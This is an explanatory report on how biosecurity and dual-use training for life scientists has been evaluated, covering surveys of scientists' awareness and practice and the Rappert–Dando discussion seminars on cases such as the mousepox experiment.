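# What biosecurity training for scientists achieved, and what it suggests for educating AI researchers

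## What biosecurity training for scientists is and how its success is measured

Biosecurity training teaches people who work in the life sciences that someone could misuse their research to cause harm, and what they can do about it. Universities, governments and scientific academies in many countries have offered it since the mid-2000s, sometimes as a single lecture and sometimes as a few hours within a research ethics course. After two decades, it is still hard to tell whether the training changes what scientists do, partly because courses seldom followed trainees back to their laboratories, and partly because the harm it is meant to prevent almost never happens. Companies that build AI models now employ engineers whose useful work could also help someone do serious damage, so it is worth knowing what biosecurity training achieved before anyone copies it.

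### Dual-use research, biosafety and biosecurity

Dual-use research has a good purpose, but someone could also use its results, methods or materials to cause harm. *Dual-Use Quickscan*, a paper about a web-based tool for assessing research, gives the example of yeast that turns sugar into opiates. Such yeast would be useful to a maker of painkillers, but also to someone who wants to make heroin at home.

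Biosafety means protection against accidental exposure to, or release of, biological agents such as viruses, bacteria and toxins. Biosecurity means protection against the theft, misuse or deliberate release of those agents and related knowledge. For example, the warning label on a laboratory freezer and the gloves beside it are biosafety measures because they help keep technicians from falling ill, while the lock and the list of people who hold a key are biosecurity measures.

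The terms "biosafety" and "biosecurity" are easy to confuse. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention (the 1972 treaty that bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons) did not agree on a common understanding of them until December 2008, according to UN Geneva's *Refinement, Structure and Focus* (2008). The World Health Organization now treats the oversight of dual-use research as a third task beside biosafety and laboratory biosecurity. The glossary to its *Global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences* (2022) also separates awareness raising, which is telling people that the risks matter, from education, which is the systematic teaching of knowledge, skills and tools. An hour's talk can raise awareness but is unlikely to provide education in this sense.

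### Why governments and academies chose education

The idea of teaching scientists about biosecurity is older than the worry about bioterrorism. The National Research Council's *Challenges and Opportunities for Education About Dual Use Issues* (2011) traces it to 1986, when a review conference of the Biological Weapons Convention endorsed including the ban on these weapons in textbooks and in medical, scientific and military courses. Few people treated this as urgent until someone sent anthrax spores through the US mail in October 2001. The Council, which advises the US government on behalf of the National Academies, was already planning a study of biotechnology and its misuse, and the attacks gave that study a larger audience.

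The National Academies' 2004 report *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* put education first among its recommendations. It asked professional societies to teach scientists about the dual-use dilemma and their own duty to reduce the risk, observing that most life scientists had given biological weapons little thought since the treaty of the early 1970s. Education also had a more practical purpose, because the study committee's plan for oversight depended on scientists' own judgement. The report named seven classes of experiment that deserved a second look, including work that would make a vaccine ineffective or help a pathogen spread. Researchers would mark on a form whether they thought a project fell into one of these classes, and a local committee would review those that did. If a scientist didn't recognise the problem, the local committee would not review the project. For the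 publication of results, the study committee relied on scientists and journals to govern themselves, because it feared that vague government categories would deter people from useful research on defence against disease.

Diplomats turned to education after negotiations on a way to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention collapsed and the member states agreed instead to meet every year on narrower subjects. In 2005 the subject was codes of conduct for scientists. The states wanted codes that were simple, clear and regularly "evaluated for effectiveness", according to UN Geneva's *States Parties to Biological Weapons Convention Conclude Meeting* (2005). They kept the codes voluntary and left scientists to work out the details, as the Arms Control Association's *States Agree to Pursue Bio Codes of Conduct* recounts. When they discussed education itself in 2008, they agreed that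 it was valuable, but few would promise to require it. The United States argued that it should be compulsory for graduate students in the life sciences, but the final document, which the National Research Council quotes, notes only that "possible mandatory components" could help.

In 2007 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which the US government had set up in 2004, proposed mandatory, continuing education on dual-use issues for everyone engaged in life sciences research. The government was still reviewing the proposal at the end of 2010. The board is better known for the phrase "culture of responsibility". The NSABB's *Guidance for Enhancing Personnel Reliability and Strengthening the Culture of Responsibility* (2011) describes a culture in which scientists examine their own work for possible misuse, communicate it in ways that reduce the danger, and hold one another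 to account. It also recommends that every course in research ethics include biosecurity and dual-use research.

In 2009 the board considered psychological testing, credit checks and polygraphs as ways to spot an insider who might steal or release a pathogen. It found no persuasive evidence that they worked and recommended strengthening the culture instead. That was reasonable, given the expense of those measures and their intrusion on privacy, but the board had no persuasive evidence that strengthening the culture would work either. Two years later it acknowledged that a fall in insider threats is "not directly measurable".

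WHO's 2022 framework made the case again for a worldwide audience, citing a "critical lack of awareness" of the risks and a lack of incentives to address them. People who quote the first point often leave out the second. Teaching can raise awareness, but it cannot by itself give junior researchers an incentive to slow down a project. *Biorisk Governance* (Opatowski, 2025), a report for the UN's disarmament research institute, describes education as one measure that works in combination with others.

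*Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*, a study of synthetic biology and dual use, shows that advocates have wanted biosecurity training both to teach scientists about misuse, so that they can talk sensibly with security officials, and to make them behave more responsibly. A course can achieve the first without the second. The training is meant for well-meaning researchers who might otherwise fail to notice a problem, or notice it and say nothing. It is not expected to stop someone determined to do harm, and the National Research Council notes that proponents of codes of conduct do not claim that codes would do so either.

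### The main formats

The cheapest format is a single lecture. A speaker explains the treaty and a few notorious experiments, usually in an hour, and the audience mostly listens. In a discussion seminar the organiser instead puts cases to a group of scientists and has them argue about whether to do the work or publish it. Brian Rappert, a British sociologist, and colleagues began a series of these in 2005 that ran to 90 seminars in 13 countries, according to Magne, Ibbotson and colleagues, in *Toward a collaborative, collective and integrative international CBRN security education*. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.)

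Online modules let people work through texts and questions alone, whenever they choose. The University of Bradford produced the first in 2006, and in 2018 the University of Bath and the company Biosecure launched a course that anyone could join.

A course unit takes up several sessions of a degree programme and may count towards a grade. It is often part of responsible conduct of research training, the general teaching on research ethics and integrity that funders in several countries require. The National Research Council favoured this placement because scientists already accept such training as part of their responsibilities to society, whereas a separate class on weapons can seem irrelevant to their work. EBRC's *Biosecurity & Bioethics Education Resource* (2025), a guide from an American association of students and postdoctoral researchers in engineering biology, suggests ways to fit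 biosecurity into existing training. How formal the teaching is varies widely from place to place. Magne and colleagues describe professors in Argentina who taught biosecurity in additional sessions outside the formal syllabus, and a Kenyan university that launched a bachelor's degree in biosafety and biosecurity in May 2024.

Team-based learning requires more work from trainees. Students prepare beforehand, take a short test alone and then again as a team, and spend the rest of the time on a problem the team must decide together. A handbook for teaching biosecurity this way appeared in 2016. In training of teachers, the trainees are lecturers who will go home and teach others. Bradford began such courses in 2011. One good workshop may reach thousands of students or none, depending on what the lecturers do afterwards.

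Compliance training is training that a rule or an employer requires people to complete, commonly a set of slides with a quiz at the end. Its one advantage over the kinds of training described above is that people who aren't interested also attend. Its success is usually measured by the completion rate, which shows only how many people clicked to the end.

### Four levels of evaluation

Donald Kirkpatrick, an American writer on workplace training, proposed judging a course at four levels: reaction, learning, behaviour and result. Businesses adopted the scheme first. *Education and Security*, Mancini's 2016 doctoral thesis at Bradford, applied it to biosecurity teaching in several countries.

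Leila, a hypothetical doctoral student, engineers yeast to make an ingredient of painkillers. In her first year she attends a two-hour seminar on dual-use research and rates it five out of five on a feedback form as she leaves. Her rating measures her reaction to the seminar, which is the first level of evaluation.

The second level is learning, which covers knowledge, skills and attitudes. After the seminar, Leila can explain what "dual-use" means, which she could not do before. She also knows that the Biological Weapons Convention exists and can explain why her yeast might interest a drug dealer.

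Fourteen months later, one of her strains works so well that anybody with home-brewing equipment could use it. She raises this with her supervisor and the university's biosafety officer before posting the full method online. This is an example of behaviour, the third level, and specifically of reporting, which means telling a responsible person or body about a risk, an incident or a suspicion of misuse.

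The fourth level is the result. The group decides to share the strain only with laboratories that can keep it secure, and a man who would have made heroin with it never gets it. Leila will never hear of him, so she cannot observe this result. For Mancini, the fourth level in biosecurity is a lower risk of deliberately caused disease, which cannot be observed either.

Success at one step of the chain doesn't guarantee success at the next. Leila might enjoy the seminar because the speaker was funny and remember nothing a week later. She might pass a quiz on the treaty but not recognise her own yeast as a case, since real cases aren't labelled "dual-use". She might recognise it and keep quiet because she needs the paper, because her supervisor dislikes delays, or because nobody told her whom to call. She might report it to an officer who files the email and does nothing. Reports can also increase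 without any learning, for example when a university adds a compulsory question to its project form.

Research on training in general gives this caution some support, but the findings are mixed. Some of the studies that Mancini reviews found little correlation between the levels. Others found that reaction correlated fairly well with later levels, while learning, behaviour and results correlated less with one another, and at least one found links among those three as well. Mancini suspects that the correlations are weak partly because researchers seldom had the chance to study the higher levels. He may be right, but that is a reason to measure behaviour rather than infer it from a quiz. His own material showed several learning gains, but he called results on behaviour and risk "scarce".

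Evidence on whether training changes behaviour is scarce partly because few trainees soon face a situation that would show it. Suppose one trainee in fifty meets a real dual-use question in a given year. A course for a hundred people would then produce a hundred feedback forms but only two chances that year to observe the behaviour it was meant to encourage.

### Counting events that did not happen

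Success is even harder to measure at the fourth level. Fire services can show that smoke alarms save lives because houses with and without alarms burn every week. Biological attacks are so rare that a country that trains all its scientists and a country that trains none will very probably both record no attacks next year, so comparing them would not show whether training prevents attacks.

There is also "no good explanation" for the near absence of biological attacks by armies or terrorists, according to CGSR (2026), the summary of a workshop at the Center for Global Security Research in California. The technical barriers seem low and deterrence seems weak. Perhaps attackers find bombs or chemicals more promising, or the taboo against biological weapons is stronger than people suppose. Until the reason is known, organisers of training courses cannot claim that their courses helped prevent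 attacks.

Even for events that do occur, detecting a difference would take an enormous study. If one laboratory in a thousand had a serious security incident each year and training halved that rate, researchers would have to follow about 47,000 trained laboratories and as many untrained ones for a year to detect the effect reliably by the usual statistical standards.

Counting warnings instead of disasters has its own problem, because the counts are ambiguous. Rappert's *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* (2014) examines why the same short list of contested experiments kept coming up even though the United States spent billions of dollars on biodefence research after 2001, much of it the kind likely to raise concern. There may have been little to find, or the people looking may not have recognised it. A rise in reports after a training course is just as ambiguous, since it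 could come from more danger or from more attention.

Evaluators usually measure something closer to the programme than its final aim. In *Evaluating the Unobservable*, a presentation to the US advisory board (NSABB), Cozzens (2011) recommended drawing up a logic model, a chain of steps from the programme to its final aim, and checking the intermediate steps that can be observed. The board adopted this approach but insisted that measures of performance cannot stand in for measures of effectiveness. Performance measures, such as whether an institution has set up a reporting system and how fast it resolves reports, show that the plan was carried out. Whether the reports concern real problems, or are frivolous or made in revenge, bears on effectiveness. A logic model also assumes that each step leads to the next. If reporting does not reduce misuse, a programme can do well on every intermediate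 step without preventing any misuse.

### What a survey, a test and a trial can show

A survey taken at one point in time can show how common a belief or a gap in knowledge is, provided that the people who answer resemble those who do not. *Unmet Expectations* (Greene, Relman and Palmer, 2025) surveyed 127 researchers at one American university and found that most fell short of what official guidance expects of them. Such a survey is poor at showing what training did. If trained scientists know more than untrained ones, the course may have taught them, or the people who signed up may already have cared more about biosecurity. Answers about behaviour are also self-reported, so they may not match what people do.

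In a before-and-after test, the same people answer the same questions before and after a course, so their earlier interest doesn't distort the comparison. To put tests with different scoring on one scale, researchers divide the difference between the two averages by the standard deviation, which measures the spread of the scores. The result is a measure of effect size called Cohen's d. If the average rises from 10 to 12 points and the standard deviation is 4, then d is 2 ÷ 4, or 0.5. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. The test doesn't show how the same people would have scored without the course. They may have done better because they had seen the questions before, or because a scandal was in the news that week. Most such tests are also given within minutes of the end of the course, when almost anyone remembers something. A second test six months later would show much more about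 how long the effect lasts (its persistence).

A randomised trial provides the missing comparison. Researchers choose at random who gets the training. With enough people, the two groups then differ at the start only by chance, so any later difference larger than chance would produce is due to the course. But trained students may share what they learned with untrained colleagues in the same laboratory, so some researchers run a cluster-randomised trial, which assigns whole laboratories or teams at random. Because members of one laboratory tend to resemble each other, a trial of twenty laboratories of ten people has less statistical power than one that assigns two hundred people individually.

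Readers need to check both how a study makes its comparison and which level it measures. A flawless randomised trial that ends with a quiz gives strong evidence about learning but none about behaviour. Comparing the number of reports to a biosafety officer before and after a course in one department does give evidence about behaviour, though it is weak.

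## Surveys of what life scientists know and do

Surveys of what universities teach, and of what scientists know and say they do, should show whether biosecurity teaching has reached most life scientists. Both kinds of survey date back to 2007 and 2008. They found few courses on misuse and patchy knowledge of the rules, though scientists felt fairly strongly that preventing misuse is partly their job. They provide much less evidence on whether the courses worked.

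### What universities taught in 2008

In *Fostering the Biosecurity Norm* (2008), Mancini and Revill examined 142 life science degree courses at 57 universities in 29 European countries. They searched online course descriptions for words such as "biosecurity", "dual-use" and "arms control", and then tried to interview the people who ran the courses. According to the National Research Council's summary of the results, only three courses offered a biosecurity module, and all three modules were optional. These courses were at the Jagiellonian University in Poland, the University of Vienna and Uppsala University. Another 36 courses, or 25%, mentioned biosecurity, often within a bioethics module. By comparison, 48% of the courses had a bioethics module.

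About 20% of the European courses referred to dual use and 23% did not. For the other 57%, there was too little information to tell, because online descriptions leave things out and few course organisers agreed to an interview. The true share could therefore be anywhere from 20% to 77%, which makes 20% a minimum rather than an estimate of how many courses taught dual use.

Researchers from the same network ran similar searches elsewhere. In the United Kingdom, they found material on dual use in 8 of 57 courses and none on the Biological Weapons Convention, though they may have missed some. In Israel, they found no biosecurity module in a sample of 35 courses in biosafety and bioethics.

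The Japanese results suggest that searching for particular terms can miss relevant teaching. Among 197 degree courses at 62 universities, the researchers found only three biosecurity modules, and 17 of the 24 people who answered their follow-up questions had never come across the term "dual use" as applied to the life sciences. Yet 94 courses had bioethics teaching that discussed how people can use and misuse science, so a Japanese student could have learned the idea without the English label.

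These surveys describe the courses universities offered, which sets only an upper limit on what students could have learned from them, since an optional module may attract a dozen students a year. In the United States, the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), a large scientific society, asked university deans about their programmes and also ran its own search. It found 14 universities that taught graduate or professional students in the biomedical sciences specifically about dual-use research.

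### What American scientists said they had changed

In August 2007, AAAS and the National Research Council e-mailed 10,000 life scientists in AAAS a questionnaire about bioterrorism, dual-use research and their own work. After six reminders, 1,570 people had completed it, a response rate of 16%, and another 384 had answered part of it, according to the National Academies' *Dual Use Research in the Life Sciences* (2009). Most respondents were academics in mid-career or later.

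The most striking result was that 260 of the 1,744 people who answered the question, or 15%, said they had changed how they conducted or managed research because they feared that someone might use it for bioterrorism. The most common change, which 156 people reported, was to say less about their research in conversation. Seventy-two had decided against working with particular scientists or students, 69 had dropped a project or experiment, and 58 had decided not to seek funding for one. Only 38 had modified a manuscript, and 24 had decided not to submit one.

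Most members of the study committee had not expected so many American life scientists to have taken steps of this kind. Other specialists also expected few. In a show of hands at a biosecurity forum in Budapest in March 2008, 43 of 59 people guessed that fewer than ten had done so, according to the National Academies. Journal screening had also suggested that such changes were rare. The American Society for Microbiology screened more than 16,000 manuscripts, which led to modifications in only four. This is compatible with the survey because most of the changes scientists reported came well before the manuscript stage, so editors would never have seen them.

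The 15% could be misleading if the scientists who answered the e-mail differed from those who ignored it. The committee could not compare the two groups because AAAS had removed the names to protect privacy. One result suggests that the sample was unusual. A quarter of respondents said they had at some time worked with select agents, the dangerous pathogens and toxins that the US government regulates, but the committee estimated that fewer than 10% of American life scientists could legally have been working with them at the time of the survey. Some respondents may have counted work they did before the rules existed, or misunderstood which agents were on the list. But people who had worked with select agents may also have been more likely to answer, and they were about twice as likely to report a change (24% against 11%).

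Cutting their share of the sample to 10% would lower the overall figure only from 15% to about 12%. Correcting for interest in the subject could lower it much further. If none of the scientists who did not answer had changed anything, the share among everyone with a working e-mail address would be below 3%. The committee was right to treat its results as hypotheses for later research.

It is also unclear how many of the changes made anyone safer. Dropping a dangerous experiment and no longer talking to colleagues about harmless work each count as one change. Some respondents wrote that foreign students and scientists were the main threat, which disturbed the committee. If a laboratory worried about misuse turns away a good student because of her nationality, a survey of this kind records that as a response to dual-use concerns, and a careless reader could mistake it for a success.

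The committee examined whether people's type of research and type of employer could explain the changes. Those who considered their own work dual-use were much more likely to have changed something (38% against 11%). The committee did not trace the changes to training, so they can't be credited to courses. The changes came in the years after the anthrax letters, when new rules on select agents and heavy news coverage could also have prompted them.

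Many respondents supported safeguards but did not know which were already in place. Among those who answered, 82% wanted scientific societies to have codes of conduct for dual-use research, but 66% did not know whether they belonged to a society that had one. Of those who thought they did, 85 named AAAS, which had no code of conduct for its members. More than two-thirds did not know whether journals in their field checked manuscripts for dual-use potential. Almost 90% agreed that the scientist leading a project should make the first assessment of its risks. Fewer supported compulsory training (55%) or more federal oversight (about a quarter).

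### A survey that included trained scientists

A much smaller 2008 survey covered training directly. Two years earlier, the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory had run discussion sessions at nine US national laboratories on the Biological Weapons Convention, dual-use research and codes of conduct. It then sent a questionnaire to attendees and other contacts there. Burkbank, Wijesinha Rose and colleagues (2008), in *Education and Outreach in the Life Sciences*, analysed 47 replies, 27 of them from attendees. The e-mail reached 173 addresses, but recipients could forward it, so the response rate is uncertain.

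Although half the respondents considered their current research dual-use and 89% said they were familiar with the Convention, only 11 of the 47 had changed how they conducted or managed research in the previous two years because of worries about misuse. Of those 11, three credited the 2006 training, three credited new guidelines and three credited their own reading (people could name more than one source). The usual changes were again to talk less about the work or to alter a presentation or manuscript.

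Only three respondents credited the training, even though the laboratory that gave it also sent the questionnaire, which might have encouraged them to do so. But some respondents may have had nothing that needed changing, since only two were running experiments in the seven classes that the US advisory board had selected for review.

More respondents had talked about dual-use research or codes of conduct than had changed their work. Thirty-two had discussed these subjects with managers, other researchers or biosafety committee members, and ten of them said the training had contributed. Burkbank and colleagues conclude that education is valuable because it raises awareness and helps scientists manage risk, rather than because it changes their research topics or publication plans. They may be right, but the survey did not measure awareness before the sessions or how well anyone managed a risk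 afterwards. The discussions are better evidence of the training's value, since talking to a biosafety committee is at least a small step towards acting on a concern.

### Awareness without application in Switzerland

In 2012 two groups published papers on bird flu viruses that they had engineered to spread through the air between mammals, and the argument over publication made dual-use research international news. *Life scientists' views and perspectives on the regulation of dual-use research*, by Engel-Glatter and Ienca, reports interviews held between October 2012 and February 2013 with 19 scientists in Switzerland who worked in microbiology, virology or cell biology. Engel-Glatter and Ienca chose people of different ages, nationalities and ranks, but the sample is too small to yield percentages for the country's life scientists.

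All 19 knew about the debate, but none had received training in dual-use issues. Almost none had thought about biosecurity in relation to their own research, although all had thought about biosafety, for which Switzerland has strict rules. They explained that their microbes were not very dangerous or did not infect humans, or that they were studying how a pathogen interacts with its host, not engineering it. Several confused biosafety with biosecurity, which is easy to do in German because *Biosicherheit* means both.

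Their reasons may have been good. None of the projects met the advisory board's definition of dual-use research of concern, and a scientist who works on a relatively harmless microbe is usually right to worry more about other things. But after months of newspaper coverage, one interviewee recognised only during the hour-long interview that the work did have dual-use potential. This is more useful to course designers than the finding of general awareness, because it suggests that people can follow a controversy closely and still assume it concerns only other people's research.

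*Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research* (Oeschger and Jenal, 2018) reports on three discussion sessions and a panel that the Swiss Academy of Sciences later held with a broader group of 46 scientists, about a quarter of them in virology or bacteriology. Those who worked with dangerous pathogens, and some in synthetic biology, described biosecurity as a normal part of planning experiments. Participants from other fields thought awareness was low among their colleagues, students, biosafety officers and heads of institutes. Graduate students said their degrees had not covered misuse, even where they had covered biosafety and scientific integrity.

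This was a series of conversations with people who had accepted an invitation, and some of their statements about awareness were guesses about absent colleagues. The split between fields is still plausible, and it fits the interviews. Only one of the more than 30 institutes represented had its own guidelines on responsible behaviour. The academy had hoped to produce a code of conduct, but most participants found the existing examples too negative or doubted that anyone could enforce a code. They asked for education and discussion instead, and the academy produced a brochure.

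In *The Dual-Use Education Gap*, Vinke, Rais and Millett (2022) examined research that carries a risk of misuse without involving pathogens, a category that export controls and many other safeguards largely miss. They surveyed life science students in the summer of 2018 in connection with iGEM, an international competition in which student teams engineer organisms, and received 192 responses from 74 universities in 29 countries. They concluded that universities had so far failed to build dual-use issues into their teaching. The survey averaged fewer than three respondents per university, too few to reveal much about any one of them. But students who enter a synthetic biology competition are probably more engaged with the subject than their classmates, so the gap is unlikely to be smaller among the rest.

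### Falling short of one's own standard

Greene and colleagues asked scientists how often they thought about risks in their own laboratory, and compared the answers with a standard the scientists had set themselves. Earlier surveys had mostly covered which rules scientists would support.

The researchers e-mailed 347 people in life science departments at one prestigious American university in January and February 2022 and offered a $20 gift card. They received 183 responses (53%) and discarded 56 from people who rushed or who failed attention checks. The remaining 127 respondents all worked in laboratories that directly manipulate DNA or RNA in living organisms, cells or viruses. Postdoctoral researchers were the largest group, and 27 were faculty members. Few handled anything very dangerous. Four worked at the second-highest level of biological containment and none at the highest.

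A computer randomly assigned each person one of four versions of the questionnaire, to keep it short. The first covered laboratory accidents (35 people), the second deliberate misuse of the laboratory's biological materials (37) and the third information release, which means publishing or sharing results that someone then uses to cause harm (33). The other 22 people answered a different set of questions.

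In each of the first three versions, respondents said how often they considered the risk in relation to their own laboratory's work, and how often a typical scientist in their research community *should* consider it, both on a scale from "never or almost never" to "daily". A postdoc who thinks about misuse once a year but believes a typical colleague should do so every month falls short of her own standard. Someone who never thinks about misuse and sees no reason why anyone should would meet their own standard, but this was rare because nearly everyone thought a typical scientist should consider each risk at least once a year.

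| Risk | Had attended training focused on it | Felt unofficially responsible for considering it | Faculty who met their own standard | Other researchers who met their own standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory accidents | 70% | 71% | 3 of 6 | 4 of 19 |
| Deliberate misuse | 13% | 82% | 1 of 7 | 1 of 24 |
| Information release | 7% | 93% | 4 of 6 | 4 of 22 |

For every risk, most respondents thought about it less often than they believed a typical scientist should. The result was worst for deliberate misuse, where only one of 24 postdocs, students and staff met that standard. These junior researchers most often answered that they had never, or almost never, thought about misuse or information release in connection with their laboratory. Large majorities also said that neither subject came up at laboratory meetings.

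A gap between respondents' own standard and their practice is easier to interpret than a low score on a quiz about treaties, because nobody can object that the surveyors chose the wrong standard. The real gap may be wider than the reported one, since people tend to exaggerate their own diligence. It may also be narrower, since it is easy to say that a hypothetical colleague should consider misuse every month without believing in so strict a standard. Greene and colleagues also concede that frequency is a crude measure. It makes more sense to think about misuse when hiring someone or drafting a grant proposal than at fixed intervals, and a student two years into the same project may have little new to consider.

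As in Switzerland, people may also have rarely considered misuse because their work offered little to misuse. Of the 91 who estimated how much harm their laboratory could do if it were careless, 71 said none or a small amount. They know their own work better than outsiders do, but their low estimates are weak evidence of safety because they had seldom considered misuse and most had never been taught to recognise this sort of risk. Some research with dual-use potential, such as computer modelling of viruses, doesn't even involve a dangerous organism.

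### Responsibility and career pressure

Most respondents felt unofficially responsible for considering the risk in their own work. For accidents, 71% agreed at least slightly that they were, compared with 82% for misuse and 93% for information release. The three risks ranked in the opposite order for training. Only about 30 people answered about each risk, so the trend could be partly chance. Another possible reason is that universities employ safety staff to deal with accidents. A student can reasonably regard accidents as partly the staff's job, while nobody else in the building is likely to be thinking about what a stranger could do with her results.

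Most of these people would already have agreed with a lecture whose main message was that scientists ought to care. The American scientists surveyed in 2007 felt much the same about assessing their own projects. In the 2022 survey, faculty members strongly agreed that considering risks was part of their job description, but fewer junior researchers thought it was part of theirs.

Career incentives worked against the feeling of duty. Most respondents thought that career pressures discouraged scientists from considering these risks, and only seven thought they encouraged it. The practical burden seemed moderate by comparison. On a scale from one to five, respondents rated the effort of dealing with misuse at 2.7 on average. For information release, the rating rose from 2.4 at the design stage of a project to 3.3 by the time of writing and publication. This rise is to be expected, because changing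 a plan takes an afternoon, while withholding a result can mean losing a paper that took three years. It is also a reason to reach researchers early, before they have much to lose.

Greene and colleagues recommend that training tell scientists how many of their peers feel responsible, reasoning that people act more readily when they know others share their view. They also want training to explain whom to call about an unfamiliar risk and to make people feel safe calling. Both suggestions are sensible, but the survey did not test either, and neither would do much about the career pressures.

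The groups were small, so the estimates are imprecise. One person in 24 is about 4%, but by the usual statistical standards the true share among similar researchers could be as high as 21%. Even then, a large majority would fall short of their own standard, so the main finding holds. The difference between misuse and accidents among junior researchers is less certain, because one in 24 and four in 19 could differ by chance. The evidence for a difference between ranks is stronger. Across all three risks, eight of 19 faculty members met their own standard, compared with nine of 65 others.

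These findings all come from one university, and Greene and colleagues warn against applying them to scientists in other countries or outside academia. They suspect that people who ignored the invitation were busier or less interested, in which case the situation at that university is worse than reported.

### Why low awareness does not show that training failed

The surveys show little sign of progress over time. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* adds Australia, Argentina, Kenya, Uganda and Ukraine to the places where researchers had found little awareness of dual-use risks by 2014. A decade later, *Biological security education needs constant and systematic promotion* still describes awareness as low and efforts to raise it as fragmented. One possible explanation is that the training does not work.

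The surveys cannot show that training failed, mainly because most of the people in them never had any. None of the 19 Swiss interviewees had been trained. At the American university in 2022, 13% of the group of 37, or four or five people, had attended training focused on deliberate misuse.

Even a very good course would barely change the results of such a survey. Suppose that 10% of untrained scientists regularly consider misuse and that training triples the share to 30%. If 13% of scientists have taken the course, the overall figure rises from 10% to 12.6%, a difference of about one person in a group of 37.

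The surveys do show a failure to deliver this teaching. Official bodies had recommended it since 2004, but 18 years later it had reached few researchers at a rich university in the country that had made many of the recommendations. The 13% may be somewhat too low, however. The question covered only instruction "primarily focused" on the risk, so it would miss twenty minutes on misuse within a general research ethics course, the arrangement the National Research Council favoured.

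The surveys don't show a trend over time either, because each asked different people different questions. The 15% who reported a change in 2007 were mostly established scientists, while the one in 24 who met their own standard in 2022 came from a group of postdocs, students and staff who were asked about their thoughts. Showing a trend would require asking similar samples the same questions several years apart. Even then, a rise might be due to the news rather than teaching, as it seems to have been among the Swiss interviewees after the bird flu papers.

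The national laboratories' survey comes closer to an answer because it allows a comparison of trained and untrained people. Twelve of 26 people who had attended the sessions agreed that restricting what scientists disclose in personal communication would reduce the threat to national security, compared with 5 of 20 who had not attended. With groups that small, the difference could easily be due to chance, and the survey did not record what either group thought before the sessions.

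## What organisers of dual-use seminars observed

In October 2004, Brian Rappert and Malcolm Dando began holding seminars in British universities, where they collected scientists' reasons for opposing the review of research for possible misuse. Dando was an arms control specialist at the University of Bradford who had trained as a biologist. A questionnaire can record such opposition but seldom shows the reasons for it, and a course would need to respond differently to a scientist who thinks that terrorists have easier methods than to one who fears for her next grant.

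The seminar organisers had considered a questionnaire and rejected it. Their earlier interviews with British academics had revealed little awareness of dual-use research, so people might misunderstand or dismiss the questions, as *Codes of Conduct for the Life Sciences* (Dando and Rappert, 2005) explains. Scientists might also feel accused and become defensive. A group discussion would let them question one another.

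The published figures for the size of the project differ mainly because it kept growing. The organisers held 25 seminars by May 2005, all but one of them in the UK. By late 2006 they had held 51, with some 1,500 participants in six countries, according to *In-Depth Implementation of the BTWC* by Rappert, Chevrier and Dando. Dando's *Biographical Sketch* later gave a total of over 2,500 people in 13 countries. Magne and colleagues count 90 seminars. If these averaged about 29 participants each, as the first 51 did, they would have reached roughly 2,600 people, which is consistent with Dando's figure.

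### How a session worked

Rappert and Dando asked life science departments for an hour in their regular research seminar series. Staff were expected to attend these seminars whatever the topic, so the audience was less self-selected than the 16% who answered the American e-mail survey of 2007. British sessions drew an average of 25 people, from students to professors. The departments were more self-selected, since fewer than a third of the 85 approached held a seminar, although several had no seminar series.

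Most of the later sessions began with an experiment on mousepox, a disease of mice caused by a relative of the smallpox virus. Australian researchers had added a gene for interleukin-4, a molecule that helps regulate the immune system, to the mousepox virus. Unexpectedly, the modified virus could overcome some mice's inherited resistance to the disease. The worry was that someone might try the same change in a virus that infects people.

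The organisers asked whether the researchers should have published the result in the *Journal of Virology*, as they did in 2001. They then asked whether one of the researchers should also have discussed it with *New Scientist*, a popular magazine, which ran the story under the headline "Disaster in the Making". For comparison, they described another team that had reportedly published similar results without any publicity and quietly told the authorities. (The organisers could not confirm this story.)

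They asked only then whether the researchers should have done the experiment at all if they had recognised the danger beforehand. Other scientists had since moved on to rabbitpox and cowpox, so they next asked whether researchers should try to foresee where a line of work might lead. Participants ended the session by discussing oversight, first through a national review committee of the kind the National Academies had proposed in the United States, and then through codes of conduct.

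The organisers tried not to give their own opinions. In early sessions, participants had talked less when the organisers did so. The organisers still pressed participants for their reasons, often by restating a claim and asking what followed from it. If there was time at the end, they explained in general terms why misuse worried them.

This neutrality made it harder to correct mistakes. Participants sometimes got facts wrong, and Rappert and colleagues were never sure how often to step in, because frequent corrections would have turned the discussion into a lecture. A facilitator who says little may therefore leave a mistaken belief uncorrected in front of the whole department.

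### The arguments against restraint

Few participants seemed to have thought about misuse before. In most groups, fewer than 10% had heard of the mousepox experiment, which was already famous among biosecurity specialists. People almost never mentioned the Biological Weapons Convention, and those who did rarely understood it. Across 24 British seminars, only 19 people volunteered any information about misuse policy, arms control or the history of biological weapons, and three of them got it wrong. Based on average attendance, those 19 were about 3% of the audience, although others may have known something and kept quiet.

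Most participants who spoke wanted scientists to be free to do and publish the experiments shown on the slides. In 15 of the seminars, Dando and Rappert counted how often they heard each objection to new controls.

| Proposed control | Objections heard more than ten times | Objections heard five to ten times |
|---|---|---|
| Review before a project starts | Someone will do the experiment anyway | Only doing it proves that it works; it alerts people to a danger; it helps in designing countermeasures |
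| Review before publication | The information will get out anyway; scientists are under pressure to publish | Publication alerts people to a danger; it helps in designing countermeasures; scientists owe the public their results; the work is hard to copy; censorship harms science |
| National review system | Nobody can judge the risks objectively; it would hinder useful research; people would evade it; the life sciences already have too many rules | Someone could abuse the system |

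The organisers had the most trouble with the argument that science is inevitable. One participant said that stopping a line of work was "almost like trying to stop the sun rising tomorrow morning". The organisers had planned a series of increasingly alarming cases, including the artificial synthesis of polio virus and the effort to recreate the 1918 influenza virus, to find out where scientists would draw a line. But no case is alarming enough to make scientists draw one if they believe that somebody will eventually do every experiment, and the organisers dropped the influenza slide.

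The organisers then tried to undermine the argument that science is inevitable. They showed how much the United States was spending on biodefence, hoping someone would point out that funders decide which science gets done, but nobody did. A more direct slide contrasting this money with the small sums spent on many tropical diseases tended to end the conversation. Waiting until participants brought up funding themselves, and then asking how that fitted with their claim of inevitability, worked better. Lecturers could use this technique, though the only evidence for it is the organisers' impression that people talked more.

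The argument that information will get out anyway is weaker than it sounds, because even if someone would eventually repeat an experiment, a delay of a few years could leave time to develop a vaccine. It is also hard to reconcile with another common argument, that publication is fairly safe because a journal article rarely contains enough detail for others to copy the work. The organisers used each argument to question the other.

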